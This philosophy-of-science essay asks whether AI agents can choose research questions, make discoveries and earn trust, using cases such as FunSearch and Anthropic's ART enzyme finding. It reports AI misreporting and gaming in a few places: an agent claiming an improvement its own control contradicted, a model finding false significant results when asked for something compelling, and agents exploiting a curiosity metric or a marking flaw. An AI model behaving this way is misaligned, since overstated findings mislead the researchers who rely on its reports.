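Even an agent that wanted only the answer would usually be working on a question someone else had chosen, and many people think choosing the problem is the hard part of science. Someone who asks which of five ions is in a sample has already decided that the sample is worth studying, that its metals matter, and what would count as an answer, so much of the scientific judgement is done before the agent starts.

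In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes setting a research agenda from carrying it out. AlphaFold carried out an agenda. Biologists already knew that they wanted the shapes of proteins, how to recognise a correct one and why it would be useful. But AlphaFold also shows that solving a problem can be the hard part, because people had wanted to predict these shapes for decades and couldn't. Choosing a problem and solving it seem to be different abilities, and a system could be very good at one and poor at the other.

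Khosrowi's first concern about systems that predict future discoveries or recommend research projects is that their predictions can make themselves true. Suppose a system predicts that a material will be important, and funding bodies respond by paying researchers to study it. Papers on the material will then appear, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not the material deserved the attention. The system may have sped up work that researchers would have done anyway or shown them something they had missed, but it may also have drawn them away from a better project. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

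Khosrowi also doubts that these systems predict the right thing. They learn from published papers, citations and collaborations, which depend partly on funding, fashion and who knows whom. A system may correctly predict that two well-connected laboratories will combine their topics, but that doesn't mean they should. The problem is similar to that of the ion agent and its marks, because the system learns to predict what scientists will pursue, and its users treat those predictions as a measure of what is worth pursuing.

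Systems trained on past research may also be good at combining familiar ideas but poor at finding new ways to think about a problem. Finally, Khosrowi points out that choosing a problem depends on values, such as judgments about which diseases matter most. It may be hard for people to settle these values first and leave the rest to the machine, because researchers often discover what is at stake only as the work proceeds. For instance, machine learning researchers came to many questions about fairness only after they had built systems in which those questions arose.

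Given these concerns, we can't establish that a machine chooses well just by checking how often its predictions come true. People wouldn't necessarily choose better, since committees of scientists also follow fashion and favour their friends.

### Curiosity as a quantity

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, are more hopeful. They propose turning scientists' motives, such as curiosity, surprise and interest, into quantities that a machine can compute and try to maximise. Simple versions already exist. Some video-game agents receive a reward for taking actions whose consequences they predict badly, so they explore what they have not yet learned to predict. Agents with this reward have learned to play many games without using the score.

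Krenn and Champion discuss two measures of surprise. Shannon's surprisal measures how unlikely an observation $e$ was, and Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes what the agent believes about the hypotheses $h$:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(e), \qquad \text{Bayesian surprise} = \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}.$$

Suppose the ion agent thinks that five ions are equally likely, and a test then shows that the ion is silver. The Bayesian surprise is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Suppose the agent then weighs the sample, and the last two digits on the balance are random. Any particular pair of digits has a probability of one in a hundred, so its surprisal is about 6.6 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it doesn't change the agent's probabilities for which ion is present. An agent that sought surprisal would keep reading the balance, whereas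 one that sought Bayesian surprise would run chemical tests.

Bayesian surprise therefore looks like a better substitute for curiosity, but an agent could exploit it too, by starting with confident but poorly founded opinions. If the agent had initially given silver only a 1 percent chance, finding silver would have given it 6.6 bits of surprise instead of 2.3.

Krenn and Champion accept that neither measure captures what scientists mean by surprise. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once somebody tries to maximise it. Interest is even harder to define. Krenn and a colleague asked more than 100 research leaders to rate over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but he and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

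Rewarding an agent for curiosity does not seem enough to show that it is only pursuing a score, since human curiosity presumably evolved because it was useful, and people are still curious. A better reason to doubt that the agent is trying to find something out is that a reward for being surprised does not give it any particular question to answer. A scientist who wonders why silver chloride dissolves in ammonia would not be content with an equally surprising fact about beetles.

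### An agent that sets its own question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left the choice of question to an agent running GPT-6.1-Sol. The instructions named no topic and only suggested societal problems that someone could study with open data. In each run, the agent had to list recent technologies, look for fields outside computer science where they might settle something nobody could settle before, write at least twelve questions and choose one. It had 12 hours to choose the question, do the study and write a paper. Fujimura reports all five runs, one of which was a pilot. (The decision to count the pilot came after three of the other results were in, which Fujimura openly describes as a departure from the plan.)

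The agents wrote 77 candidate questions and completed five papers without human advice on the research. One paper was on whether satellite data could detect a year's change in tree cover, and another was on how much can be learned from published weather forecasts about the chance that several places will be too hot at once. Two of the five main results were negative or null.

Only AI models judged the papers. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed every paper twice and rated them at or near the level of a conference workshop, but mostly below the main programme of a leading conference. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. This fits the view that agents now find it harder to choose a good question than to carry out the study, although nobody has checked the scores against human judgement.

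The agent's choice of question was also less free than it sounds. Fujimura had written the procedure, including six checks that each question had to pass and the criteria for choosing among those that passed, and had revised the instructions over 13 earlier development runs. When given no research area, the agent thought of two questions, picked one about probability and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. When the area was computer science, it mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned things like storage and caching, apparently because the instructions limited the run's own storage. After Fujimura removed the research area and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so this was not a controlled experiment, but Fujimura's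 sentence seems to have strongly influenced which questions the agent considered.

The agents scored their own questions on unpredictability, one of Fujimura's criteria. But according to 19 of the 20 outside reviews, the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Agents may not be good judges of how surprising the answers to their own questions will be.

In the last run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. It had planned a control with scrambled data and written a rule in advance for qualifying its claims. The scrambled data changed the results about as much as the real data, but the agent reported the improvement in its draft without applying the rule. A reviewing agent with access to the records objected, and the first agent then wrote that it had not established any improvement.

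Gunsilius and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol. When they asked it for something compelling, it found a significant result in 88 percent of trials where there was no effect. Fujimura instructed it to submit negative results as they were, and it submitted two. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that the request largely determines whether the agent behaves like an inquirer. They also suggest that the agent aims to follow its instructions, since someone who wanted the answer would have reported the lack of an effect in both cases.

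### Can a borrowed question become one's own?

Doctoral students often begin with a question their supervisor chose, and nobody thinks this prevents them from doing science. Suppose a student has to find out whether a pesticide is killing the fish in a lake. At first she collects water samples because that is the job. By her second year she has noticed that the fish die after hot, still nights, suspects the water is running out of oxygen, and tells her supervisor that the pesticide is the wrong thing to study. She has made her supervisor's question her own, because she knows what it was for and can tell when a different question would serve that purpose better.

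On this view, it doesn't matter much who thought of the question. Fujimura's agents wrote their own questions, but chose among them by adding up scores on somebody else's criteria. In Trehan and Chopra's project, one agent proposed ideas, people selected the one about detecting jailbreaks, and other agents carried it out. Yet when the method failed, the agents went on to investigate why, which looks more like what the student did.

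The agents may appear to be trying to find something out only because they also had to produce a paper, and explaining the failure was a good way to get one. To test which aim an agent had, we could tell it that another group had already answered the question convincingly. An agent that wanted the answer should read that group's paper and then either stop or move on to whatever the paper left open, while one that wanted a publication should look for a minor variation the group had not tried. A student with a thesis due might also look for a variation, since people can want both the answer and a publication.

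The student's question stays with her after the project ends, and years later a remark in a lecture on another subject may show her what she missed. Most research agents lack this advantage, because an agent that exists for a single run can't come back to anything. Fujimura's agents had instructions not to look at earlier runs, and the first question each of the five came up with was about heat.

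## Can a system make a discovery without knowing what it has done?

An agent that exists for a single run might still find something important during it. That alone may not make it a discoverer, because people sometimes find important things without making a scientific discovery. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an, China, struck what looked like bits of broken pottery and sculpted bodies. Archaeologists worked out that the pieces belonged to the Terracotta Army, the clay soldiers at the tomb of China's first emperor. The farmers found the pieces first, but it sounds odd to say that they made an archaeological discovery, perhaps because they didn't know what they had found.

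### Competence, and knowing how far it goes

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, argues that AI models can't yet make discoveries independently. She accepts that they are good at recognising patterns and can generate hypotheses and suggest research directions. But she holds that a discovery is an epistemic achievement that takes more competence and self-reflection than present models have.

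Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue against her and spell out her two conditions. Under the competence condition, a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. The finder can show this competence by reaching the finding through the kind of reasoning the field uses, or by explaining afterwards why it matters. Under the reflection condition, the finder must also have some insight into their own competence, so that they know what their methods can and can't establish.

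The search for Tiktaalik meets both conditions. In 2004, after years of looking, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler, Farish Jenkins and their teams found the fossil on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. Tiktaalik had fins and scales like a fish, but also a flat head, a mobile neck and strong ribs, so it belonged to the transition from fish to land animals. Unlike the farmers at Xi'an, the team knew enough biology and geology to say what was missing from the fossil record and which rocks might contain it, and they understood the limits of their tools.

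AI systems seem to fail the competence condition because nobody can tell how they reach their results. A system may have relied on the feature that matters or on an accidental one, and the reasons a language model gives may not be the reasons it acted on. Eulig's agents, for example, separated muons from electrons with a measure they explained wrongly. As for reflection, a model can attach probabilities to its answers, but Bergamaschi Ganapini doubts that these amount to insight into its own reliability.

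Duede and Friedman point out that if a system's opacity prevents us from telling whether it is exercising competence, we should suspend judgement about whether it has made a discovery, not deny it. Some philosophers add a third condition, that a discoverer needs broad knowledge of the domain, but this doesn't rule out discovery by AI systems in general either. Marta Halina raised the condition in discussing AlphaGo, which played the board game Go brilliantly but could not transfer its skill to other games. Later programs could, and language models are more general still. So even if her conditions are right, whether an AI system can make discoveries depends on what that particular system can do.

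### Revealing gaps and bridging them

Duede and Friedman think that these conditions describe how people usually make discoveries, and that philosophers have mistaken them for what a discovery is. On their account, a discoverer is someone or something whose work reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge. The Tiktaalik team bridged a gap, because biologists already knew that a stage was missing between fish and land animals. Other discoveries reveal a gap by finding something that doesn't fit existing theories.

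Duede and Friedman's main example of revealing a gap is the discovery of the first pulsar. In late 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a second-year doctoral student monitoring the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She noticed that one patch of sky produced bursts unlike anything else on the chart, and that they recurred at a fixed interval. She thought of them as "scruff" and, according to Duede and Friedman, could not explain them or say whether they fitted any astrophysical model. She collected more data and took it to Antony Hewish, and he and others established that the source was a new kind of object. Hewish received a Nobel Prize and she did not, and the resulting controversy would make little sense if she hadn't discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery requires neither competence nor reflection.

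The case counts against requiring a discoverer to be able to explain why her finding matters, but it is much weaker evidence against requiring reflection. Duede and Friedman say that her only relevant insight may have been that she did not know what to think, and they treat this as almost no insight at all. But knowing that your training does not cover what you are looking at is insight into your own competence, the kind that leads people to investigate further. She also had the more basic competence of knowing the chart's usual markings well enough to see that these were different. A visitor glancing at the same chart would probably have missed them.

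She also knew that she was investigating an anomaly. She did not know that it was a pulsar, but she represented the question of what was producing it and let that question guide what she did next. Her case suggests a weaker condition than Bergamaschi Ganapini's, namely that a discoverer must recognise that there is something to find out and act on it. This condition also explains why the farmers don't qualify. If one of them had dug up many broken pots before, seen that this was something else, and stopped work on the well to ask a museum about it, crediting him with a discovery would be much less odd, even if he knew no archaeology.

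Duede and Friedman reply that a suitably programmed AI with no capacity for reflection might also have gone on collecting data. That is true, since an engineer could set the telescope to take extra readings whenever it detected something unusual. But it would take them after a burst of interference as readily as after a pulsar signal, and somebody would still have to notice which readings raised a question.

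### A rule for filling boxes

Bell Burnell's case is not a clear example of discovery without awareness, so Duede and Friedman's argument depends heavily on their example of an AI discovery, which concerns a problem called online bin packing. A worker faces this problem when she packs parcels of different sizes into identical boxes as the parcels arrive on a conveyor belt. She wants to use as few boxes as possible, but she has to place each parcel before she sees the next one. Because the best arrangement depends on parcels that have not arrived yet, she needs a rule of thumb. The two standard ones are first-fit, which puts the parcel in the first box that has room, and best-fit, which puts it in the box where it will leave the smallest gap.

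Romera-Paredes and colleagues, whose work Duede and Friedman describe, looked for a better rule by placing a language model inside an evolutionary search. They wrote a packing program with one part missing, a function that scores each open box according to how desirable it would be to put the next item there. The search then repeated these steps:

1. The language model receives the program and writes the missing function.
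2. The completed program packs a test sequence of items.
3. An evaluator checks that no box has overflowed and scores the function by how many boxes it used. Fewer is better.
4. Functions that work go into a database, and the rest are discarded.
5. The search picks some high-scoring functions at random from the database and shows them to the model, with a request to improve on them.

After about a million rounds, the search produced a rule that nobody had considered. The model's developers had trained it on a large amount of computer code but had not specialised it in mathematics.

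The new rule begins by giving every box with enough room a score $S$, using a formula that also came out of the search. It then finds the box that best-fit would choose and replaces that box's score with

$$S^{*} = S \cdot s - (r - s)^4,$$

where $s$ is the size of the item and $r$ is the room in the box before the item goes in, so that $r - s$ is the gap left over. The item goes into whichever box now has the highest score.

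Suppose an item of size 30 fits in two boxes, each with a starting score of 40 (invented to keep the sums easy). If the item would leave a gap of 2 in the tighter box, that box's new score is $40 \times 30 - 2^4 = 1184$, so the item goes there. If the gap would be 6, the new score is $1200 - 1296 = -96$, so the item goes into the other box. The rule uses the tightest box only when the fit is nearly perfect, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item can fill.

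Duede and Friedman say that the AI system discovered this rule, just as Bell Burnell discovered the pulsar, although no part of it reflected on its own competence or understood mathematics in general. The system also lacks the awareness that Bell Burnell had. In each round the model receives some code and a request to improve it, with no memory of the other rounds. The search continues in the same way whether or not the latest function is a breakthrough. If the system did discover the rule, it is possible to make a discovery without knowing it.

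But it is not obvious which system would count as the discoverer. Duede and Friedman first credit the whole framework, including the evaluator and the database, but later say that the language model bridged the gap, because the researchers could not have done it alone. The model could not have done it alone either, because it could not tell good functions from bad ones until the evaluator ran them. And being necessary for a discovery does not make something the discoverer, since Bell Burnell could not have found the pulsar without the telescope, and nobody credits the telescope with the discovery.

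They also want to exclude calculators and the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, arguing that these only speed up the search for answers people could in principle reach without them. But that may also be true of the search for a packing rule, since the new rule is short and a sufficiently patient person could in principle have tried a million variations by hand.

According to Duede and Friedman, if discovery required awareness, we would have to say that the rule simply appeared. A less mysterious explanation is that the researchers discovered it. They knew that better rules ought to exist, decided what "better" would mean, built a method for finding them and recognised the result. They didn't know in advance what the rule would be, but the Tiktaalik team had not seen Tiktaalik before finding it either.

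Another of their examples has a similar weakness. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts the structure of a protein, P2, which no human technique could have mapped, and an automated process that then builds a cure for baldness around it. They rightly observe that it would be very strange to say that scientists can now use the structure of P2 but that it "was not discovered". This supports the claim that there has been a discovery, but "was discovered" doesn't specify who made it, so we could accept the claim while denying that AlphaFold was the discoverer.

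### Success at what?

The gap account also relies on the word "succeed". By digging the well, the farmers uncovered something that historians' accounts of the Qin dynasty could not accommodate, so they seem to have revealed a gap. Duede and Friedman exclude the farmers for exposing it by accident. They also exclude Bergamaschi Ganapini's example of a Roman child who fell through a hole into the emperor Nero's buried palace. They say that falling through a hole is not succeeding at revealing a gap in our knowledge.

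This is plausible, but hard to explain without bringing back what they wanted to remove. People usually succeed at things they are trying to do. If the farmers' digging was not a success because they were trying to get water, not to learn anything, then a discoverer must aim to find something out. If success doesn't require trying, their digging would seem to count as a success.

Duede and Friedman could answer that success only requires a process that tends to reveal or bridge gaps. The packing search is such a process and digging wells is not, whatever anybody is aiming at. This is probably their best option, but it would count many other things as discoverers, including a telescope that automatically flags unusual sources, since that also tends to reveal gaps. Anyone who accepts this is using "discoverer" to mean roughly "the thing that turned up the result". That is a respectable use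 of the word, and in that sense a system can clearly make a discovery without knowing it.

They seem inclined towards this use themselves. They say that discoverers deserve credit and praise for crossing a gap, but also that calling an AI system a discoverer does not make it a scientist or a candidate for a prize. If crossing the gap were enough to deserve praise, it is unclear why the system that found the packing rule should get none.

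### A discovery with many hands

Some philosophers would credit a discovery to the model and the researchers together. Khosrowi leaves open whether machine learning systems already do part of a researcher's job, and cites earlier work with Elinor Clark. Clark and Khosrowi hold that the discoverer is usually a collective of people and other things, each contributing in its own way and to its own degree.

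They imagine a research assistant called Eric who knows no biochemistry. He follows instructions to calculate the distances and angles between the parts of a protein, so quickly and accurately that the team could not manage without him. It seems wrong to call Eric the discoverer of the protein's structure, but also wrong to treat him as equivalent to his calculator. AlphaFold's position is similar. On the collective view, we don't have to call either of them a discoverer or a mere tool. We can ask how relevant their contributions were, how easily the team could have replaced them, and how much supervision they needed.

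This fits the packing rule well. The researchers posed the problem and built the evaluator, the model supplied functions that they probably would not have thought of, and earlier computer scientists supplied best-fit, which the new rule uses. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, thinks that tool, collaborator and discoverer will become harder to tell apart when several specialised agents share the work. The scientist may then do little more than define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it.

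The collective view also gives a natural answer about awareness. A research agent could be like the technician who measures antibodies without knowing what the study is for, while the rest of her team knows. But the view leaves open how much of the team can lack this knowledge. If the lead investigator left as well, and nobody remaining knew what the measurements were for, the group would only be producing readings, and somebody would have to make the discovery from them later.

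### Belonging to science

Other critics locate the problem in the social practice of science rather than in what a model lacks inside. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who contrasts a computational system with the "full-blown shared practice of science". He describes that practice as a continuing process of interpretation and negotiation that depends on its participants' values and biases and on who gets to take part. A predictive model receives only a small slice of it. He calls systems that combine various AI components to approximate it "computational Frankensteins".

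Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, holds that science is a distinctly human enterprise. AI models don't learn directly from the world, because people have to build the datasets that describe it to them. In her view, AlphaFold provides no new knowledge by itself and only lets people analyse existing information more efficiently. She thinks that scientists create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards, and that science gets its authority from shared human goals and experiences. She argues that automating science completely would make it a caricature of itself.

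Her example is the double helix. She says that no test could verify the structure of DNA when researchers first proposed it, and that the discovery took generations. The first claim isn't quite right, since Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images supported the structure from the start, but Franklin's part is good evidence that discoveries have more than one author. It doesn't follow that every author must be human. AlphaFold also seems to do more than analyse existing information. If a biologist uses it to learn the shape of a protein that nobody knew before, there is new knowledge, even if only the biologist has it.

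The sociologist Harry Collins makes a more precise version of the social argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He starts with BACON, an early program that people in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what to count as data. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including some that people could never make because they lack the speed or endurance. He puts protein folding in this category, and the packing rule surely belongs there too. But much of science consists of deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins thinks a system can do that only if it takes part in a community of scientists who can invent new language for problems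 that nobody foresaw.

Collins holds that human intelligence exists in groups, not in individual brains. English, for example, changes in ways no single speaker controls. People absorb a group's knowledge by immersion, as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. He says a perfect mimic would be good enough, even without consciousness. Language models come closer than any earlier AI because they have absorbed so much of groups' writing, but he thinks this only makes them look like members of those groups.

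The discovery of pulsars fits his account of how science works. When Bell Burnell saw the bursts, astronomers had no word for what produced them, so she called the marks "scruff". They had to agree that the marks were a signal before "pulsar" could mean anything. But the case also suggests that other people can supply the new language after the finding. An agent that flagged the bursts and left astronomers to name them would have done much of what she did.

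The idea that a discoverer must belong to a community is also ambiguous. Imagine a castaway who wants to know which of the island's plants makes her ill. She eats them one at a time, several days apart, and finds that the cause is a berry unknown to botanists. She dies without telling anyone. She has surely discovered something about the berry without a community taking part, although she learned from other people how to reason about causes. So it is plausible that a discoverer must have learned from a community, but not that she must currently be in one. A language model has also learned from scientists, in a different way, and whether it has learned in the right way depends on the old dispute about what a model can get from text.

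Collins could reply that the castaway's problem needed no new language, and that his claim concerns the frontier of research. His argument is strongest there, because a model's training text ends before the community has settled how to talk about its newest problems. This is a reason to expect a model to have difficulty at the frontier, but it doesn't prove that a model can't make discoveries there. An agent that spent a year in a laboratory's meetings and message channels would encounter the new language as it formed, and we could observe whether the agent could help to form it.

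### Standing

Duede and Friedman consider the social objection in the form of a condition they call the Standing Principle. Under this principle, somebody who finds something has discovered it only if they have the appropriate standing to present it to the relevant scientists. Standing might mean being seen as trustworthy by colleagues, taking part in giving and asking for reasons, or having the right institutional credentials.

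One way to resist this view is to find a discoverer who had no standing. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that more women were dying of childbed fever in his maternity ward, and worked out that handwashing reduced it. Other physicians rejected his findings and ostracised him, and he died in an asylum. He had medical training, so he is not a perfect counterexample, but Duede and Friedman ask us to imagine the same story about a complete outsider. It seems clear that she would have made the discovery even though nobody listened. The castaway is a more extreme case.

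Duede and Friedman grant that present AI systems usually lack standing, but question whether there is a principled reason to keep withholding it from systems that make essential contributions. They see standing as a product of social history, not as part of what makes science a source of knowledge.

This answer is convincing if standing means credentials, which scientists could award to anything. Autoscience Institute, a company, submitted four papers by its AI system, Carl, to a conference. Reviewers who did not know who had written the papers accepted three of them, according to Undark. People had helped with the papers to varying degrees. The papers' contents did not change when the reviewers learned about Carl. The answer is less convincing if standing means taking part in giving and asking for reasons. Nobody can confer that kind of standing on a system just by agreeing to, because the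 system has to be able to defend a claim when somebody challenges it and withdraw the claim when the challenge succeeds. But that kind of standing concerns who can answer for a discovery, and the castaway example suggests that a discovery can come before it.

Duede and Friedman also accept that the capacities they call inessential are useful. A scientist who can explain why her finding matters saves other people from having to work out whether it is worth their time. If AI systems make discoveries without being able to explain why they matter, Duede and Friedman think institutions will have to find another way to work out which ones are worth people's time.

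### An odd pattern in a virus

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced what the company called a discovery by its own model, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. They first noticed it as an unusual repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria.

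The new system involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that researchers told Claude to search public databases for interesting examples that nobody had characterised. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent noticed a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to a reverse transcriptase gene in a virus that infects bacteria. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* adds that the agents counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work.

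According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the surrounding system, which includes the repeats and a protein of unknown function. The company calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, and nobody knows what it does. Experiments indicate that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs, as CRISPR's do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the finding as preliminary, and that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called it "genuinely intriguing". Other scientists had not yet reviewed the finding.

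Some biologists were annoyed. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post in which one of them wrote that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The article accepts that narrowing down so many candidates was useful, but objects that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments like a microscope, and calls for clear criteria for what counts as a discovery.

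The objection that this was the easy part is a fair judgement of how much Anthropic has shown, but it doesn't settle whether there was a discovery. Noticing CRISPR's repeats was also the easy part, and so was noticing the scruff. Both findings look important now because of what other people later worked out. Few people will care who first saw the ART repeats if they turn out to do nothing.

### Four years in Copenhagen

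Within days, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen cast doubt on the company's account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said the new finding matched their work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, a Turkish report of his interview with the New York Times, names him as Mestre and says his team had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, but had not published its findings. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had been steered partly by his team's work, and said he thought it important to raise the possibility.

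Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those inputs. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. The other two, if true, answer his worry, but outsiders can't easily check them. Even if his team had the idea first, that alone would not show that Claude got it from them. Scientists often reach the same result independently, and Amodei said that a group at Stanford had described a comparable but distinct system.

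Bergamaschi Ganapini's conditions give a less clear answer here than for the packing rule. Claude compared the arrangement with known systems and checked the literature, as a competent biologist would. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues from Anthropic, emphasises that ordinary search programs find only the features they were programmed to look for, whereas Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The preprint traces this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Those signals explain how Claude detected the repeats, but not why it treated them as worth investigating, which is what would show competence. They also don't show that Claude had insight into its own reliability.

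The agent did fairly well by the weaker condition that Bell Burnell's case suggested. It picked out something odd, and its next steps were aimed at finding out whether anybody had seen it before. But its instructions were to find interesting, uncharacterised enzymes, so looking for oddities and checking whether they were new were part of the task. The agent would have been doing its job badly if it had ignored the repeats, while Bell Burnell could have monitored the chart adequately even if she had ignored the scruff.

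For Duede and Friedman, the test is whether Claude revealed a gap in knowledge, and the Copenhagen team's work raises the question of whose knowledge they mean. If they mean public knowledge, the gap was still there in September, because the team had not published. But if Mestre's worry were correct and Claude had absorbed the idea from his team's conversations, Claude would still have brought the system to public attention. A leaked email might have done the same, and nobody credits a leak with a discovery. Duede and Friedman therefore need to add that the discoverer must have worked the result out. How Claude reached the result then matters again, as well as whether the result was new.

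This case is easiest to explain on the collective view. The discoverers would include Anthropic's scientists, who set the search and did the experiments, the agents, the researchers who had identified the enzyme, and the people who collected the DNA. If the Copenhagen team's conversations had contributed, the team would belong to the collective too. If not, it would be a separate collective that reached the result earlier and published nothing. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude discovered the system, but a few paragraphs later it describes a new kind of biology in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

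Collins might well accept that the agents had made a discovery but not be very impressed, because he regards molecular biology as "hypernormal" science. He means that it keeps exploring a domain whose basic entities and relationships scientists no longer dispute, so a machine can make progress in it as it can in chess. On that view, the enzyme would be weak evidence that agents can do science at the frontier. As for standing, the preprint's title credits autonomous AI agents with the discovery, but its six authors are all people, who will have to defend it to other biologists.

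Nobody outside Anthropic can now reconstruct exactly where the idea came from, but an experiment could test whether these agents can notice such an arrangement without help. Researchers could invent several arrangements of genes and repeats that no biologist has ever described and hide them in a copy of the database, along with some repeats produced only by errors in assembling the DNA. They could then run the same search without mentioning repeats. If the agents reported the invented systems and rejected the errors, it would be hard to maintain that they needed a hint from Copenhagen. If they reported both equally readily, they would be good at finding repeats but have little idea what makes one worth reporting.

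## Does trust in AI-generated research depend on whether the AI understands it?

A biologist who wants to build on the ART finding has to decide how much to trust it. She could judge the agents that found it by how often they get such things right, as she would a microscope, or by the reasons they had, as she would a colleague. Whether the agents understood their work seems to matter much more if she is relying on their reasons, since she can trust a microscope without it having any.

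### Geiger counters and mathematicians

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what justifies scientists in believing an instrument or an expert, and whether either justification also applies to deep learning, the method behind both AlphaFold and language models.

Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose from a gas in an electric field, that electron frees others, and the counter detects the resulting charge. The user doesn't have to know any of this. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes without knowing how lenses magnify, because they could test where the telescopes worked, and glass keeps bending light the same way. Other instruments, such as a computer simulation of a double pendulum, carry out a procedure. To rely on one of these, a scientist has to know which principles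 the procedure applies and when they hold.

A deep learning model fits neither description. Its output depends only on its input, so no physical process connects the output to the world the way ionisation connects the counter's reading to radiation. The model does carry out a procedure, but nobody can say what principles the procedure applies.

Trust in experts is different again, because it assumes that they have good reasons for what they say. In Duede's example, a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that referees have checked it. This is enough only because the chain of trust ends with somebody who has the proof. Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them, so the chain never reaches a person who has them.

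Duede also denies that a good track record is enough to justify relying on a model. Models that do equally well on test data can behave very differently on new data, and in many fields unusual events are common enough that any test will miss some of them. But he thinks scientists can still have a new kind of justification for relying on these models. One promising source is experiments on the models themselves, like those scientists usually do on the things they study.

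His argument is about models that turn an input into a prediction. A research agent is in a better position because it gives reasons and, if it operates a real instrument, the instrument connects it to the world. "The precipitate dissolved in ammonia" is a good reason to think the precipitate was silver chloride, and a chemist can assess that reason even if it did not influence the model's answer. Mathematicians' published proofs are likewise much tidier than the reasoning that led to them. The comparison with an expert therefore works better for a research agent than for AlphaFold, if the agent's report contains everything a reader needs to judge the conclusion.

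### Trying to get it right

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists don't even have to trust one another. He says that to trust a scientist is to act and believe as if she has good reasons for what she says, while to rely on her is to assume only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager can't trust any hitter to hit the ball, since even Ty Cobb, one of the best in history, failed more often than not. The manager still relies on his best hitters and puts them in the line-up. Similarly, a lost hiker relies on directions from a stranger who isn't sure of them, then asks the next person they meet.

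Machery discusses a senior scientist who discovered that a junior colleague had been making up his data. She had stopped looking at his original data after his exciting first results. Machery thinks she needn't give up research or force herself to trust people again. She can rely on colleagues if she has real evidence that they are competent and mean well.

This attitude seems sensible for a research agent, but it assumes that the agent has aims. If it has none, we can rely on it only as we rely on a thermometer, which doesn't try to be right, and that is not what Machery means. If it does have aims, it matters which ones. Machery allows that people may try to have good reasons out of self-interest or habit, so an agent that wanted only full marks would qualify as long as it needed good reasons to get them. It would stop qualifying once it found a flaw in the marking that let it get full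 marks without good reasons. A user who can't tell whether this has happened should do what the hiker does.

Other philosophers think trust is indispensable. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, holds that the trust science depends on is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions. AI systems can't, so scientists can only rely on them, and must do so blindly because the systems are opaque. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI-based science avoids this difficulty. Koskinen's worry does seem to apply to some results much more than others, because scientists aren't relying on an opaque system blindly if they can check its output another way.

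### Choices that nobody reports

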